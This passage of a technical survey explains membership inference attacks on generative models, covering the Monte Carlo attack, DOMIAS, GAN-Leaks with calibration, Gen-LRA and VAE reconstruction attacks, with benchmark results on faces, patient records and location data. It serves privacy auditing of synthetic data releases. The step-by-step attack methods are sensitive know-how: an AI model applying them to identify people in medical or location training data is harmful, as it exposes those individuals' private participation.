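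Here $d$ is a distance measure and $n$ is the total number of samples. The score estimates the probability that the model generates a sample very close to the record. A smooth density estimate (kernel density estimation), in which every sample contributes according to its distance from the record, did no better than guessing.

### Choosing the radius and the distance

If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the attack only measures how typical a record is. If it is too small, no sample falls within that distance of any record, and every record scores zero. Hilprecht and colleagues tried fixed cut-offs, such as the closest 0.1% of all distances between records and samples, but it worked better at every sample size to set $\varepsilon$ to the median of the distances from each candidate record to its nearest sample.

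Their pool contained equal numbers of members and non-members, and the attacker labelled the top half as members. Under the median rule, exactly half of the records have at least one sample within $\varepsilon$, so the attacker labels those records as members. For single records, it therefore makes no difference how many samples beyond the first fall within $\varepsilon$. The attack selects the half of the pool with the smallest distances to the nearest generated sample. Chen and colleagues use the same distance as the score in GAN-Leaks.

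Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure distance, since a handwritten digit moved sideways by one pixel can end up far from the original. Hilprecht and colleagues tried three alternatives:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. They kept 40 for the small greyscale images and 120 for CIFAR-10, and measured Euclidean distance along those directions only. On MNIST, they computed them from a separate set of real images, so that neither members nor non-members influenced the result.
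- Histograms of oriented gradients divide an image into cells and count which way the edges in each cell run.
- Colour histograms count how many pixels have each intensity of red, green and blue.

### Results of the Monte Carlo attack

They trained DCGANs and VAEs on a random tenth of each dataset, drew a million samples from each model, and tested 100 members against 100 non-members at a time, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

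The Monte Carlo attack did best against a VAE trained on 6,000 MNIST digits, where 59.9% of the records it labeled as members were in the training set. Drawing ten million samples instead of one million didn't help. LOGAN's surrogate, trained on a million samples from the same kind of VAE, did no better than guessing. The Monte Carlo attack was markedly weaker against a GAN trained on the digits, and it was weak against both kinds of model on the other datasets.

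| Victim model | PCA distance | Other distance |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, Fashion-MNIST | 54.3% | 50.7% (gradient histograms) |
| GAN, Fashion-MNIST | 51.6% | 50.6% (gradient histograms) |
| VAE, CIFAR-10 | 51.8% | 49.8% (colour histograms) |
| GAN, CIFAR-10 | 51.3% | 49.5% (colour histograms) |

Both CIFAR-10 models produced blurry images with unrecognisable objects, so Hilprecht and colleagues expected an attack that depends on near-copies to fail. But the discriminator of the CIFAR-10 GAN identified members with 97.6% accuracy. The GAN had memorised its training images very well, and nearly all of the memorised detail stayed in the discriminator. On Fashion-MNIST the discriminator reached only 51.5%, so there was little memorised detail that could leak through the samples.

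More training data and higher dropout both protected the VAE. On MNIST, doubling the training set cut the attack's accuracy from 59.9% to 57.1%, and doubling it again cut it to 50.8%. Raising the dropout rate from the standard 10% to 30% and 50% cut accuracy to 53.2% and 51.5%, but the generated digits became blurrier.

### Dividing by the density of real data

Counting samples near a record has another flaw, which has nothing to do with images. A record may have many generated neighbours because the model memorised it, or simply because many real people are like it. The samples alone can't distinguish the two. van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, gave the attacker a second dataset: real records from the same population that the model never trained on. Their attack, DOMIAS, scores a record by

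$$\frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

where $p_G$ is the density of generated records around $x$, and $p_R$ is the density of real ones, estimated from the reference data.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 synthetic patients and 10,000 real reference patients, and counts how many in each set resemble each of four candidates. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Synthetic patients nearby | Reference patients nearby | Ratio |
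|---|---|---|---|
| Common type, member | 220 | 200 | 1.1 |
| Common type, non-member | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Rare type, member | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Rare type, non-member | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

An attacker who uses the synthetic count alone to name two people as members picks the two common patients, one of whom is not a member. The common non-member has 200 synthetic neighbours only because the population contains many similar patients. Dividing by the reference count removes this effect, and the two members then rank highest. The rare member, who looked safe by the raw count, is more exposed than the common one.

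The ratio can also be unreliable where data are sparse. If the reference set happened to contain only one patient near the rare non-member, the ratio would rise to 4 and the attacker would wrongly conclude that the non-member was in the training data. Van Breugel and colleagues note that small errors in $p_R$ can cause large errors in the score.

They also proved that the ratio doesn't depend on how the data are expressed. Replacing income by its logarithm, for instance, stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. This divides the density at $x$ by a stretching factor $|J(x)|$, which can change a ranking by density even though the table contains the same information. The factor cancels in the ratio because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

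### What DOMIAS found

van Breugel and colleagues tested mainly on tables. On a dataset of California house prices, they generated synthetic records with TVAE, a VAE designed for tables, and compared DOMIAS with both LOGAN attacks that fit this setting (the surrogate and the classifier given non-members), the Monte Carlo attack and two versions of GAN-Leaks. DOMIAS had the highest AUC whatever the size of the training set and the number of epochs. All the attacks improved with fewer training records and longer training, and all fell to nearly 0.5 when the training set was large.

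Dividing by the reference density $p_R$ gave DOMIAS most of its advantage. Replacing a simple density estimator with a neural network helped less, and only when there was enough data. Even without reference records, a rough estimate of $p_R$ from published summary statistics worked better than using $p_G$ alone.

On a private dataset of about 40,000 heart-failure patients, the attack worked best on a small group who took a particular type of blood-pressure drug. Most of the older attacks did worse on this group than on patients in general, so a hospital relying on them would have concluded that its most exposed patients were the least at risk. Khalil and colleagues also found that risk was concentrated among outliers when they studied classifiers.

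van Breugel and colleagues then used DOMIAS to compare eight generators on the housing data, plotting the quality of the synthetic records against the attack's AUC. As a baseline they took the real records and added random noise. Three of the GANs did worse than this: WGAN-GP, CTGAN (a GAN for tables) and PATE-GAN (a GAN trained with differential privacy). At the same level of leakage, their data were further from the real distribution than noisy copies of real records. TVAE was among the best.

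They found no sign that VAEs leak more than GANs, which contradicts Hilprecht and colleagues. The two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect, including data type, architecture and attack, so neither settles which model leaks more. Their result does suggest that the VAE's shorter route from record to decoder doesn't necessarily make its samples more revealing.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

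Later tests on tables were larger and ran under conditions much closer to a real release. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained nine generators with default settings on 48 public datasets and generated as many synthetic records as there were training records. They held back a fifth of each dataset, half as the attacker's reference data and half as non-members. They then ran several attacks on each synthetic dataset and kept the best result for each.

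| Generator | Type | AUC of best attack | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | GAN | 0.544 | 3.9% |
| AdsGAN | GAN with a penalty for copying | 0.546 | 4.1% |
| TVAE | VAE | 0.551 | 4.4% |
| PATE-GAN | GAN with differential privacy | 0.536 | 3.8% |
| RealTabFormer | Built on a language model | 0.594 | 7.2% |

The GANs and the VAE leak almost the same amount, and all of them leak less than the newer RealTabFormer, which also produces more realistic data. By the formula that Jebreel and colleagues use, if 10% of the pool were members, only about a third of the records that an attack on TVAE's data flagged as members at a 1% false-positive rate would be members.

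Even these figures may be too high, because picking the best of many attacks after seeing the results favors lucky ones. In a table of 1,000 rows, only 100 records serve as non-members, so an attack that scores at random would place about 1% of the members above all of them. The luckiest of ten independent random attacks would place about 3% above them. Ward and colleagues report that the best attack finds about 3% of members at a false-positive rate of zero for CTGAN and TVAE, and they interpret these members as a perfectly detectable part of the training set. Chance could produce a similar figure in small tables, but a much smaller one in large tables.

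When PATE-GAN's privacy parameter, epsilon, is set to 1, differential privacy should keep an attack's true-positive rate below about 2.7 times its false-positive rate, apart from a tiny allowance. The best attack caught 2.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 28 to 1. Ward and colleagues conclude that PATE-GAN can fail to protect its training data. A faulty implementation could explain this result, but so could selecting an attack that did best by chance.

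### Which attack to use

The older attacks ranked near the bottom of this benchmark. Ranked by AUC among ten attacks, the Monte Carlo attack came eighth on average and LOGAN ninth, even though LOGAN's surrogate had been adapted to use reference data. DOMIAS came sixth, just behind an attack that uses only the distance to the nearest synthetic record and needs no reference data. DOMIAS did worse here than in van Breugel and colleagues' own tests, possibly because the reference set was only an eighth as large as the training set and so gave a noisy estimate of $p_R$.

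The Data Plagiarism Index (DPI) had the best average rank. It finds a record's nearest neighbours in the combined synthetic and reference data, then divides the number of synthetic neighbours by the number of reference neighbours. This is similar to the counting in the invented table.

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, argue that DOMIAS asks the wrong question. A high ratio shows that the generator produces too many records in some region, but not that this particular record is the cause. Their attack, Gen-LRA, estimates the density of real data twice, once from the reference set $R$ and once from $R$ with the candidate $x$ added, and compares how well each explains the synthetic records $S$ near $x$:

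$$\log \hat{p}(S \mid R \cup \{x\}) - \log \hat{p}(S \mid R)$$

If adding the candidate makes the synthetic data noticeably more likely, the candidate was probably in the training set. In the Gen-LRA paper's tests on 1,525 synthetic datasets, this attack came first more than twice as often as any other.

Gen-LRA's lead doesn't hold everywhere. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, ran eight attacks on 2,565 combinations of generator, dataset and random seed. On average, Gen-LRA ranked behind four others, including DOMIAS. DPI came first most often, but in only 16% of cases. Combining all the attacks, by averaging their scores or by voting, gave better average ranks than any single attack. An attacker who doesn't know the generator would do well to combine attacks, and a publisher who tests with only one is likely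 to underestimate the leakage.

### A few exposed records behind a low average

An attack with an AUC of only 0.55 can still seriously expose a few people. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.554 and an accuracy of 53.8% for one dataset generated by TVAE. But at a false-positive rate of one in a million, the attack identified between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 members. If 10% of the pool were members, between 92% and 99% of the people it flagged would be members. The paper proposes that the true-positive rate at such low false-positive rates should not exceed 20 times the false-positive rate, and this dataset exceeds that limit. Measuring such a low false-positive rate directly requires at least a million non-members, which few publishers have.

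Many publishers judge privacy without running attacks, by checking whether the synthetic records are, on the whole, closer to the training data than to held-out data. If they aren't, the publishers treat the dataset as private. This test uses the distance to the closest record (DCR), and *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) found that it misses leakage that membership attacks detect. In the Synth-MIA benchmark, a similar measure was only weakly correlated with the success of the best attack (0.225, where 1 would be perfect correlation). An attacker can use DCR to score one person, but a summary over the whole table can hide the few records that the generator has copied closely.

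The expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues also advised against using such similarity measures on their own. It recommended reporting the success of membership attacks relative to guessing, calculated over all records rather than a group chosen in advance as vulnerable. Van Breugel and colleagues advise publishers to measure the extra risk to particular subgroups as well. In the heart-failure data, an average over all 40,000 patients would understate the risk to the small group on the blood-pressure drug.

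## The latent input and the generator's weights: searching for a record

An attacker who can choose the latent codes can search for an output that resembles a particular record. The attacker tries a code, compares the output with the record, changes the code, and keeps any change that brings the two closer. Researchers call this inversion, and an attacker can do it with access to either the latent input or the generator's weights. An attacker with only published samples must hope that one of them happens to resemble the record.

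In GAN-Leaks, Chen and colleagues assume at all these levels of access that a record the generator can reproduce closely is probably a member. The attacks differ mainly in how the attacker finds the closest copy.

### Three searches

The rule assumes that the more likely a generator is to produce a record, the more likely the record is to be a member. A GAN's generator doesn't assign probabilities to records, so Chen and colleagues estimate them from $k$ samples:

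$$P_G(x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \exp\big(-L(x, G(z_i))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the distance between the record and a sample. A sample at distance 2 adds about 0.14 to the sum and one at distance 10 adds 0.00005, so the closest few samples make up nearly all of the sum. Chen and colleagues keep only the closest sample, because including more made almost no difference. The score is then the reconstruction error, the distance from the record to the closest output the attacker can find.

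An attacker who has only samples from the generator collects $k$ of them and takes the one nearest to the record. In the experiments, $k$ was 20,000, the size of the largest training set.

An attacker with access to the latent input looks for the code $z$ that minimises the distance $L(x, G(z))$. The owner's service returns outputs but no gradients, so the attacker has to find by trial which changes to the code help. Chen and colleagues use Powell's method (1964), which starts with one direction for each entry of the code and moves along each in turn to the point where the distance is smallest. It then replaces one of the directions with the direction of the overall move and repeats. Every trial uses a query, and a code with 100 entries needs about 100 line searches per round, so even the 10 rounds that Chen and colleagues allowed would take thousands of queries per record.

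An attacker with the weights can run the generator privately and compute, in one backward pass, how the distance changes with every entry of the code. Chen and colleagues feed these gradients to L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature and choose better steps. They allowed up to 1,000 iterations and report that this search still took much less computation than Powell's method. Hu and colleagues also describe an attack that trains a neural network to produce the code.

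A search can get stuck at a code that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Chen and colleagues therefore ran L-BFGS twice, once from the average code and once from the code of the nearest sample, and kept the better result. To check that this worked, they searched for images the generators had produced, for which an exact code must exist. For each of four face GANs, the search found a visually identical copy more than 99% of the time.

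Inversion doesn't always work so well. A year earlier, *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) had used L-BFGS to invert several GANs. On one of them, a single search found a plausible copy for only 68% of training images and 67% of held-out ones. Ten restarts raised the rates to 98% and 99%. On another GAN, trained on photographs of bedrooms, the search never exactly recovered even images the GAN itself had generated. A failed search gives a large reconstruction error whether or not the record was in the training set, so a generator that is hard to search can look private when it isn't. An audit by inversion should therefore first test whether the search can recover the generator's own samples.

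### Measuring the distance

For faces, the distance has three terms:

$$L(x, G(z)) = \lambda_1 \|x - G(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{LPIPS}}(x, G(z)) + \lambda_3 \big(\|z\|_2^2 - \dim(z)\big)^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between pixels. With this term alone, a blurry copy counts as a close match, because blur changes each pixel only a little. The second term, LPIPS, compares the two images' features in a pretrained image network and is more sensitive to missing detail.

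The third term keeps the latent code realistic. If a code has 100 entries drawn from a standard Gaussian, the sum of their squares will be close to 100. Without this penalty, the search might find a good copy at a code whose squares sum to 1,000, which the generator would practically never receive in normal use. Such a copy would show that the generator can be forced to produce the record, which is weak evidence that the record shaped its training.

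Chen and colleagues set the weights $\lambda$ to 1, 0.2 and 0.001. They dropped the third term for attackers who had only samples, since those samples already come from realistic codes. For medical records and location data, they used only the squared difference.

The extra terms produced sharper copies and made the search succeed more often, but they hardly improved the attack. With pixel differences alone, the AUC against the four face GANs was between 0.54 and 0.62, and the full distance raised it by at most 0.01. When Webster and colleagues replaced pixels with features from a pretrained network, the copies were no better and sometimes worse.

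Inversion also avoids much of the problem that small shifts in position cause for pixel distance, because the search can shift the generated image too.

### Calibration

Some records are easy for any generator to copy. A face looking straight ahead against a grey wall will have a low reconstruction error whether or not it was in the training set, while a face half hidden by a patterned scarf will have a high one even if it was. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a second generator, the reference model, which they train on similar data that doesn't include the candidate records. The calibrated error is the victim model's reconstruction error minus the reference model's:

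$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = L\big(x, G_v(z_v^*)\big) - L\big(x, G_r(z_r^*)\big)$$

where $G_v$ is the victim generator, $G_r$ the reference generator, and $z_v^*$ and $z_r^*$ are the best codes that the attacker found for each.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Photograph | Victim's error | Reference's error | Calibrated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, member | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Plain, non-member | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
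| Detailed, member | 0.30 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Detailed, non-member | 0.43 | 0.42 | +0.01 |

An attacker who labels every photograph with an error below 0.20 as a member misclassifies the plain non-member and the detailed member. No other threshold would get all four right, because the detailed member has a larger error than the plain non-member. After calibration, a threshold of −0.03 classifies all four correctly. The detailed member now stands out most, because the victim copies it far better than a generator that never trained on it.

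Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for subtracting the two errors. Let $\ell(x, \theta)$ be the reconstruction error for $x$ of a generator with weights $\theta$, and let $\theta_v$ be the victim's weights. If half the pool are members, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x \text{ is a member} \mid \theta_v) = \sigma\left(\log \frac{P(\theta_v \mid x \text{ is a member})}{P(\theta_v \mid x \text{ is a non-member})}\right)$$

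where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The fraction compares how likely training was to end at these weights with $x$ in the training set and without it.

Next, they assume that training ends at weights $\theta$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(-\sum_j \ell(x_j, \theta))$, where the sum runs over the members. Weights that copy the members well are then more likely. Under this assumption the fraction becomes

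$$\frac{\exp(-\ell(x, \theta_v))}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\big[\exp(-\ell(x, \theta'))\big]}$$

where $\theta'$ ranges over the generators that training could have produced without $x$. The numerator is large if the victim copies $x$ well, and the denominator is large if other generators would have copied it well anyway. If all those other generators would give $x$ nearly the same error, one reference model with weights $\theta_r$ can stand in for the average. The logarithm of the fraction is then $-\ell(x, \theta_v) + \ell(x, \theta_r)$, so the probability of membership is approximately $\sigma(-L_{\text{cal}}(x))$. Informally, the theorem says that the best possible attacker would threshold the calibrated error.

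The argument also assumes that the training records are independent and that no weights are more likely than others before training. The assumption about training is the hardest to accept for a GAN, whose objective contains no reconstruction error, but it fits a VAE better. The theorem's probabilities shouldn't be taken literally. For the detailed member in the example, the formula gives only 53%, and measuring the distance in different units would change that figure. Chen and colleagues use only the ranking.

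Calibration is closely related to the density ratio in DOMIAS. GAN-Leaks estimates a record's density as $\exp(-L)$, so subtracting one error from the other gives the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. Calibration also has a similar weakness. If the victim's training data contained many people in hats and the reference data contained none, the reference model would copy hats badly, and photographs of people in hats would look like members even if they were not.

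### Results by level of access

Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of data:

- CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They used at most 20,000, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.
- MIMIC-III is a public database of intensive-care patients. After removing duplicates they had 41,307 records, each a list of 1,071 yes-or-no entries.
- The Instagram data covered 34,336 people who had checked in at least 100 times in New York between 2013 and 2017. Each record gave a person's position at 2,024 points in time, with the gaps filled in by interpolation.

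They trained four GANs on the faces. PGGAN starts with tiny images and adds layers to make larger ones. WGANGP limits the size of the discriminator's gradients to stabilise training. The other two were DCGAN and VAEGAN, a hybrid like the DCGAN+VAE that Hayes and colleagues attacked. They also trained WGANGP on the medical and location data, and MEDGAN, a GAN designed for patient records, on MIMIC-III.

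The table gives each attack's AUC on the face GANs, which were each trained on 20,000 photographs. The first two rows and the last are earlier attacks, and the other three are GAN-Leaks with calibration.

| What the attacker has | Attack | PGGAN | WGANGP | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Monte Carlo | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Samples | LOGAN's surrogate | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
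| Samples | Nearest sample | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Latent input | Powell's method | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Generator's weights | L-BFGS | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Discriminator | LOGAN's ranking | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

The paper reports 0.66 for the L-BFGS attack on WGANGP in this comparison and 0.64 in the table that shows the effect of calibration. The difference is too small to change the ranking.

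Each additional part helps an attacker against PGGAN, and the discriminator helps by far the most. DCGAN's generator leaks almost nothing (0.55), but attacks using its discriminator reach 0.83. Hilprecht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

VAEGAN reverses the order. Its generator (0.76) leaks more than its discriminator (0.61), and more than any other generator in the table. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction error in its training objective. Searching the decoder of a plain VAE worked better (0.94). The VAEGAN also produced the worst images of the four, so poor image quality is not evidence that a model's weights are safe to publish. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, was 53, against 15 for PGGAN (lower is better).

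The explanation is plausible, and some experiments by Webster and colleagues support it. They compared inversion errors on training and held-out faces. For three GANs trained on 26,000 faces, the median errors differed by at most 2.2%, which is consistent with chance. They then trained a generator without a discriminator, assigning each training image a fixed random code and teaching the generator to turn the code into the image. With 1,024 training images, the median error on held-out faces was four times as large as on training faces. With 8,192 it was about a fifth larger, and with 26,000 they detected no difference.

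Those tests don't show that a GAN would have leaked less on a training set of the same size, because Webster and colleagues couldn't train good GANs on the smaller sets. At 26,000 images, the only size at which they could compare the two methods on faces, neither showed detectable overfitting. Their test also used raw errors, where differences in how hard images are to copy can hide a small effect of membership. Calibration addresses this problem.

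The comparison of access levels also has a weakness. Chen and colleagues divided the faces into members and non-members in two ways. One assigned photographs at random, and the other assigned people, so that every photograph of a chosen person was a member. The uncalibrated figures behind the main comparison match those for the division by person, which is easier for the attacker. As with Hayes and colleagues' ten-person set, part of the score then measures whether the person was in the data, not whether a particular photograph was. Whether the person was included is what matters to someone worried about being in a medical dataset, but the figures overstate how well an attacker could pick out single images.

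### What latent control adds, and what the weights add

The next table shows the change in AUC when the attacker's access goes from samples to the latent input, and separately from the latent input to the weights.

| Division of the faces | Step | PGGAN | WGANGP | DCGAN | VAEGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uncalibrated | Latent input | +0.04 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Random, uncalibrated | Weights | −0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
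| By person, uncalibrated | Latent input | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| By person, uncalibrated | Weights | +0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.05 |
| By person, calibrated | Latent input | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| By person, calibrated | Weights | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.17 |

An attacker who can choose the latent code does better against nearly every model, and drawing more samples is a poor substitute. Against PGGAN, the nearest-sample attack had an AUC of 0.54 with 20,000 samples and 0.55 with 100,000, while ten rounds of Powell's method reached 0.58. A service that lets users adjust the codes therefore leaks more than a large published synthetic dataset, though limiting the number of queries per user would make the search harder.

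Without calibration, the weights add very little except against VAEGAN. They let the attacker search faster and more thoroughly, but for the other three models this improves the copies of non-members about as much as those of members. The large gains for PGGAN and VAEGAN appear only after calibration. This may be because a rough search leaves random error in both reconstructions, and subtracting one from the other doesn't remove it.

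The reference models may also explain some of the gain. For attackers without the weights, Chen and colleagues calibrated every face GAN against the same PGGAN trained on LFW. For attackers with the weights, they used a reference with the victim's architecture, reasoning that such an attacker would know it. They don't report a gradient search with the generic reference, so it isn't clear how much of VAEGAN's 0.17 gain comes from the gradients rather than the better-matched reference. An attacker who had only latent input but guessed the architecture could train the same reference and might do better than the table suggests.

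Chen and colleagues conclude that publishing a generator's weights carries a high privacy risk. Their evidence is strong for VAEGAN, but for PGGAN it depends on the attacker using calibration and the dataset being divided by person. For WGANGP and DCGAN, releasing the weights would expose little more than already letting users control the latent code, at least to this attack.

### The effect of training-set size

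The number of training records often matters more than which part of the model the attacker has. The table gives AUCs for the medical and location data, with GAN-Leaks calibrated. Chen and colleagues did not run Powell's method on these data.

| Victim | Attack | 64 records | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGANGP, MIMIC-III | LOGAN's surrogate (samples) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
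| | Nearest sample | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| | Generator's weights | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| | Discriminator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| MEDGAN, MIMIC-III | LOGAN's surrogate (samples) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| | Nearest sample | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| | Generator's weights | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| | Discriminator | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| WGANGP, Instagram | LOGAN's surrogate (samples) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
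| | Nearest sample | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| | Generator's weights | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| | Discriminator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With 64 training records, every attack on WGANGP is close to perfect, almost regardless of what access the attacker has. An attacker with 20,000 samples has about 300 for each training record, so if the generator has memorised the records, the samples will include a near copy of each one without any search.

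As the training set grows, the attacks on the generator weaken much sooner than the attack on the discriminator. With 8,192 patients, the attack on WGANGP's discriminator still reaches an AUC of 0.98, while an attacker who has the generator's weights reaches only 0.59. Keeping the discriminator private is therefore very effective for a model trained on 8,000 patients, but almost useless when there are only a few dozen.

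The weights matter most between these extremes, though not for every model. With 512 patients, MEDGAN's weights gave 0.75, compared with 0.58 for its samples. For the Instagram data, the weights never beat samples by more than about 0.02.

On the location data, with 4,096 people in the training set, the uncalibrated attacks did no better than guessing, with or without the weights. Calibration raised their AUC to 0.65 with samples and 0.67 with weights. It slightly lowered the AUC of attacks using MEDGAN's weights, from 0.99 to 0.96 with 64 patients and from 0.88 to 0.87 with 128, although Chen and colleagues state that calibration improved the results at every size.

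The attack's success on faces declined similarly. Without calibration, the attack on PGGAN's weights had an AUC of 0.95 with 1,024 training photographs, 0.83 with 2,048 and 0.62 with 4,096. But Chen and colleagues kept the number of training iterations the same for PGGAN, so each photograph in a set of 1,024 was used four times as often as each one in a set of 4,096. Some of the apparent benefit of more data may come from less repetition, and a developer with a small dataset could get part of that benefit by stopping training earlier.

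They warn that membership is highly likely to leak if a GAN has fewer than 10,000 training records and its owner releases the generator or its samples. The warning is fair for WGANGP with 2,000 patients but too strong as a general rule, since for MEDGAN with 4,096 patients the nearest sample gave only 0.52 and the weights 0.57. Hospitals with rare-disease cohorts of a few hundred patients have the most reason to take it seriously.

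### Larger models and newer tests

GAN-Leaks depends on the generator being more likely to produce its training records than similar records it never trained on. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, point out that this holds only when the generator overfits, and that earlier studies made overfitting likely by training on small sets, often a tenth of the data or less. They tested the attack on a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. The model was trained on 25,000 images, half of CIFAR-10's training set.

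With samples only, GAN-Leaks correctly judged whether an image was in the training set 50.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A gradient search through all the denoising steps would have taken too much computation, so Duan and colleagues estimated the best accuracy it could reach by supplying a nearly exact latent code for each image, which gave 61.5%. Their own attack, which measures the model's error at individual denoising steps, reached between 81% and 89% on the same model. The model therefore did leak which images it was trained on, but the distance to the closest output was a poor way to detect this.

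*White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) similarly judges that GAN-Leaks works well with calibration on datasets of fewer than 1,000 images but weakens on large ones. Chen and colleagues' own results for faces agree with this, though their attack was still effective on MIMIC-III with 2,048 patients.

A recent test on medical data found even less leakage. In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of generator, including a GAN and a VAE, on intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III. Each record followed nine measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, over 288 points in time. Several versions of the nearest-sample attack, along with the Monte Carlo attack, DOMIAS and others, worked on smaller training sets but did no better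 than guessing once the training set exceeded 500 records.

Zhumagambetov and colleagues also ran a check that weakens the result for some of the attacks. They gave each attack the real training records instead of synthetic ones, which should have made members easy to identify. The calibrated version of GAN-Leaks still did no better than guessing with 16,000 records, and two other attacks stopped working above 250. Those attacks would therefore have missed any leakage in larger synthetic datasets. The study also left out attacks on the weights, which the researchers consider rarely realistic. Their finding supports publishing synthetic time series from a reasonably large cohort, but it doesn't cover publishing the generator.

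Newer evidence also complicates the claim that the discriminator is the leakiest part of a GAN. In *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026) ranked records by discriminator score for two GANs that generate people's movements. The AUC was 0.70 for MoveSim, trained on recorded journeys, and 0.50 for LSTM-TrajGAN, trained on weekly records of check-ins in New York. Chen and colleagues' Instagram data also came from New York check-ins, but there the discriminator's AUC was at least 0.93 at every dataset size they tried.

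The difference may come from the architecture, the length of training or the data, and the two studies differ too much to tell which. LSTM-TrajGAN's score doesn't mean that a discriminator for location data is safe to release. Bouras and colleagues didn't search either generator for copies of the training records, so it is unknown whether MoveSim's generator leaks more or less than its discriminator.

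## Encoder and decoder together: reconstruction error in VAEs

An attacker who has only a generator must search for the latent code whose output comes closest to a record. A VAE's encoder removes the need for this search by mapping the record directly to codes from which the decoder can rebuild it. An attacker with both networks can, for example, pass a patient's record through the model, compare the reconstruction with the original, and treat a close match as evidence that the patient was in the training set.

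### The reconstruction attack

Hilprecht and colleagues published this attack in 2019 alongside their Monte Carlo attack. For each candidate record $x$, the attacker takes four steps:

1. Run the encoder on $x$, which returns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of the code.
2. Draw $n$ codes $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from that Gaussian.
3. Run the decoder, $\text{Dec}$, on each code to get $n$ copies.
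4. Average the distances between the copies and $x$, and put a minus sign in front so that closer copies score higher.

$$\hat{f}_{\text{rec}}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\text{Dec}(z_i) - x\|$$

Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in single draws. In preliminary tests 300 draws worked well, though the final results use a million per record on the greyscale images and 100,000 on CIFAR-10. The decoder can process many draws at once, whereas each query in a search such as Powell's method depends on the results of earlier ones.

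The score is nearly the same quantity that training maximised. If the decoder's output is the centre of a Gaussian with a fixed variance $s^2$, then

$$\log p_\theta(x|z) = -\frac{\|x - \text{Dec}(z)\|^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}$$

The first term of the VAE's objective is the average of this expression over the encoder's codes for $x$. The attack estimates the same average, but uses the plain distance instead of its square and leaves out the divergence term. Training pushed the first term up for every member in every epoch, but never directly for a non-member. So the attack is the VAE counterpart of thresholding a classifier's loss.

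Attacks based on reconstruction error also work on other models that rebuild their input. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026), for example, hides parts of a heart recording and measures how well the model fills them in.

### Results on images

Hilprecht and colleagues tested this attack on balanced pools, as they did the Monte Carlo attack, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The last column, calculated from their accuracies, gives the share of accusations that would be correct at the same threshold if only 10% of the pool were members.

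| VAE's training data | Dropout | Accuracy | Correct accusations, 10% members |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6,000 digits | 10% | 70% | 21% |
| MNIST, 12,000 digits | 10% | 62% | 15% |
| MNIST, 24,000 digits | 10% | 57% | 13% |
| MNIST, 6,000 digits | 30% | 58% | 13% |
| MNIST, 6,000 digits | 50% | 54% | 11% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random tenth | 10% | 57% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, random tenth | Not stated | 98.5% | 88% |

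The Monte Carlo attack did worse than the reconstruction attack on all of these models. Training on four times as much data cut the reconstruction attack's lead over guessing from 20 percentage points to 7. On the smallest training set, increasing dropout cut the lead to 8 points and then 4, but it also blurred the digits.

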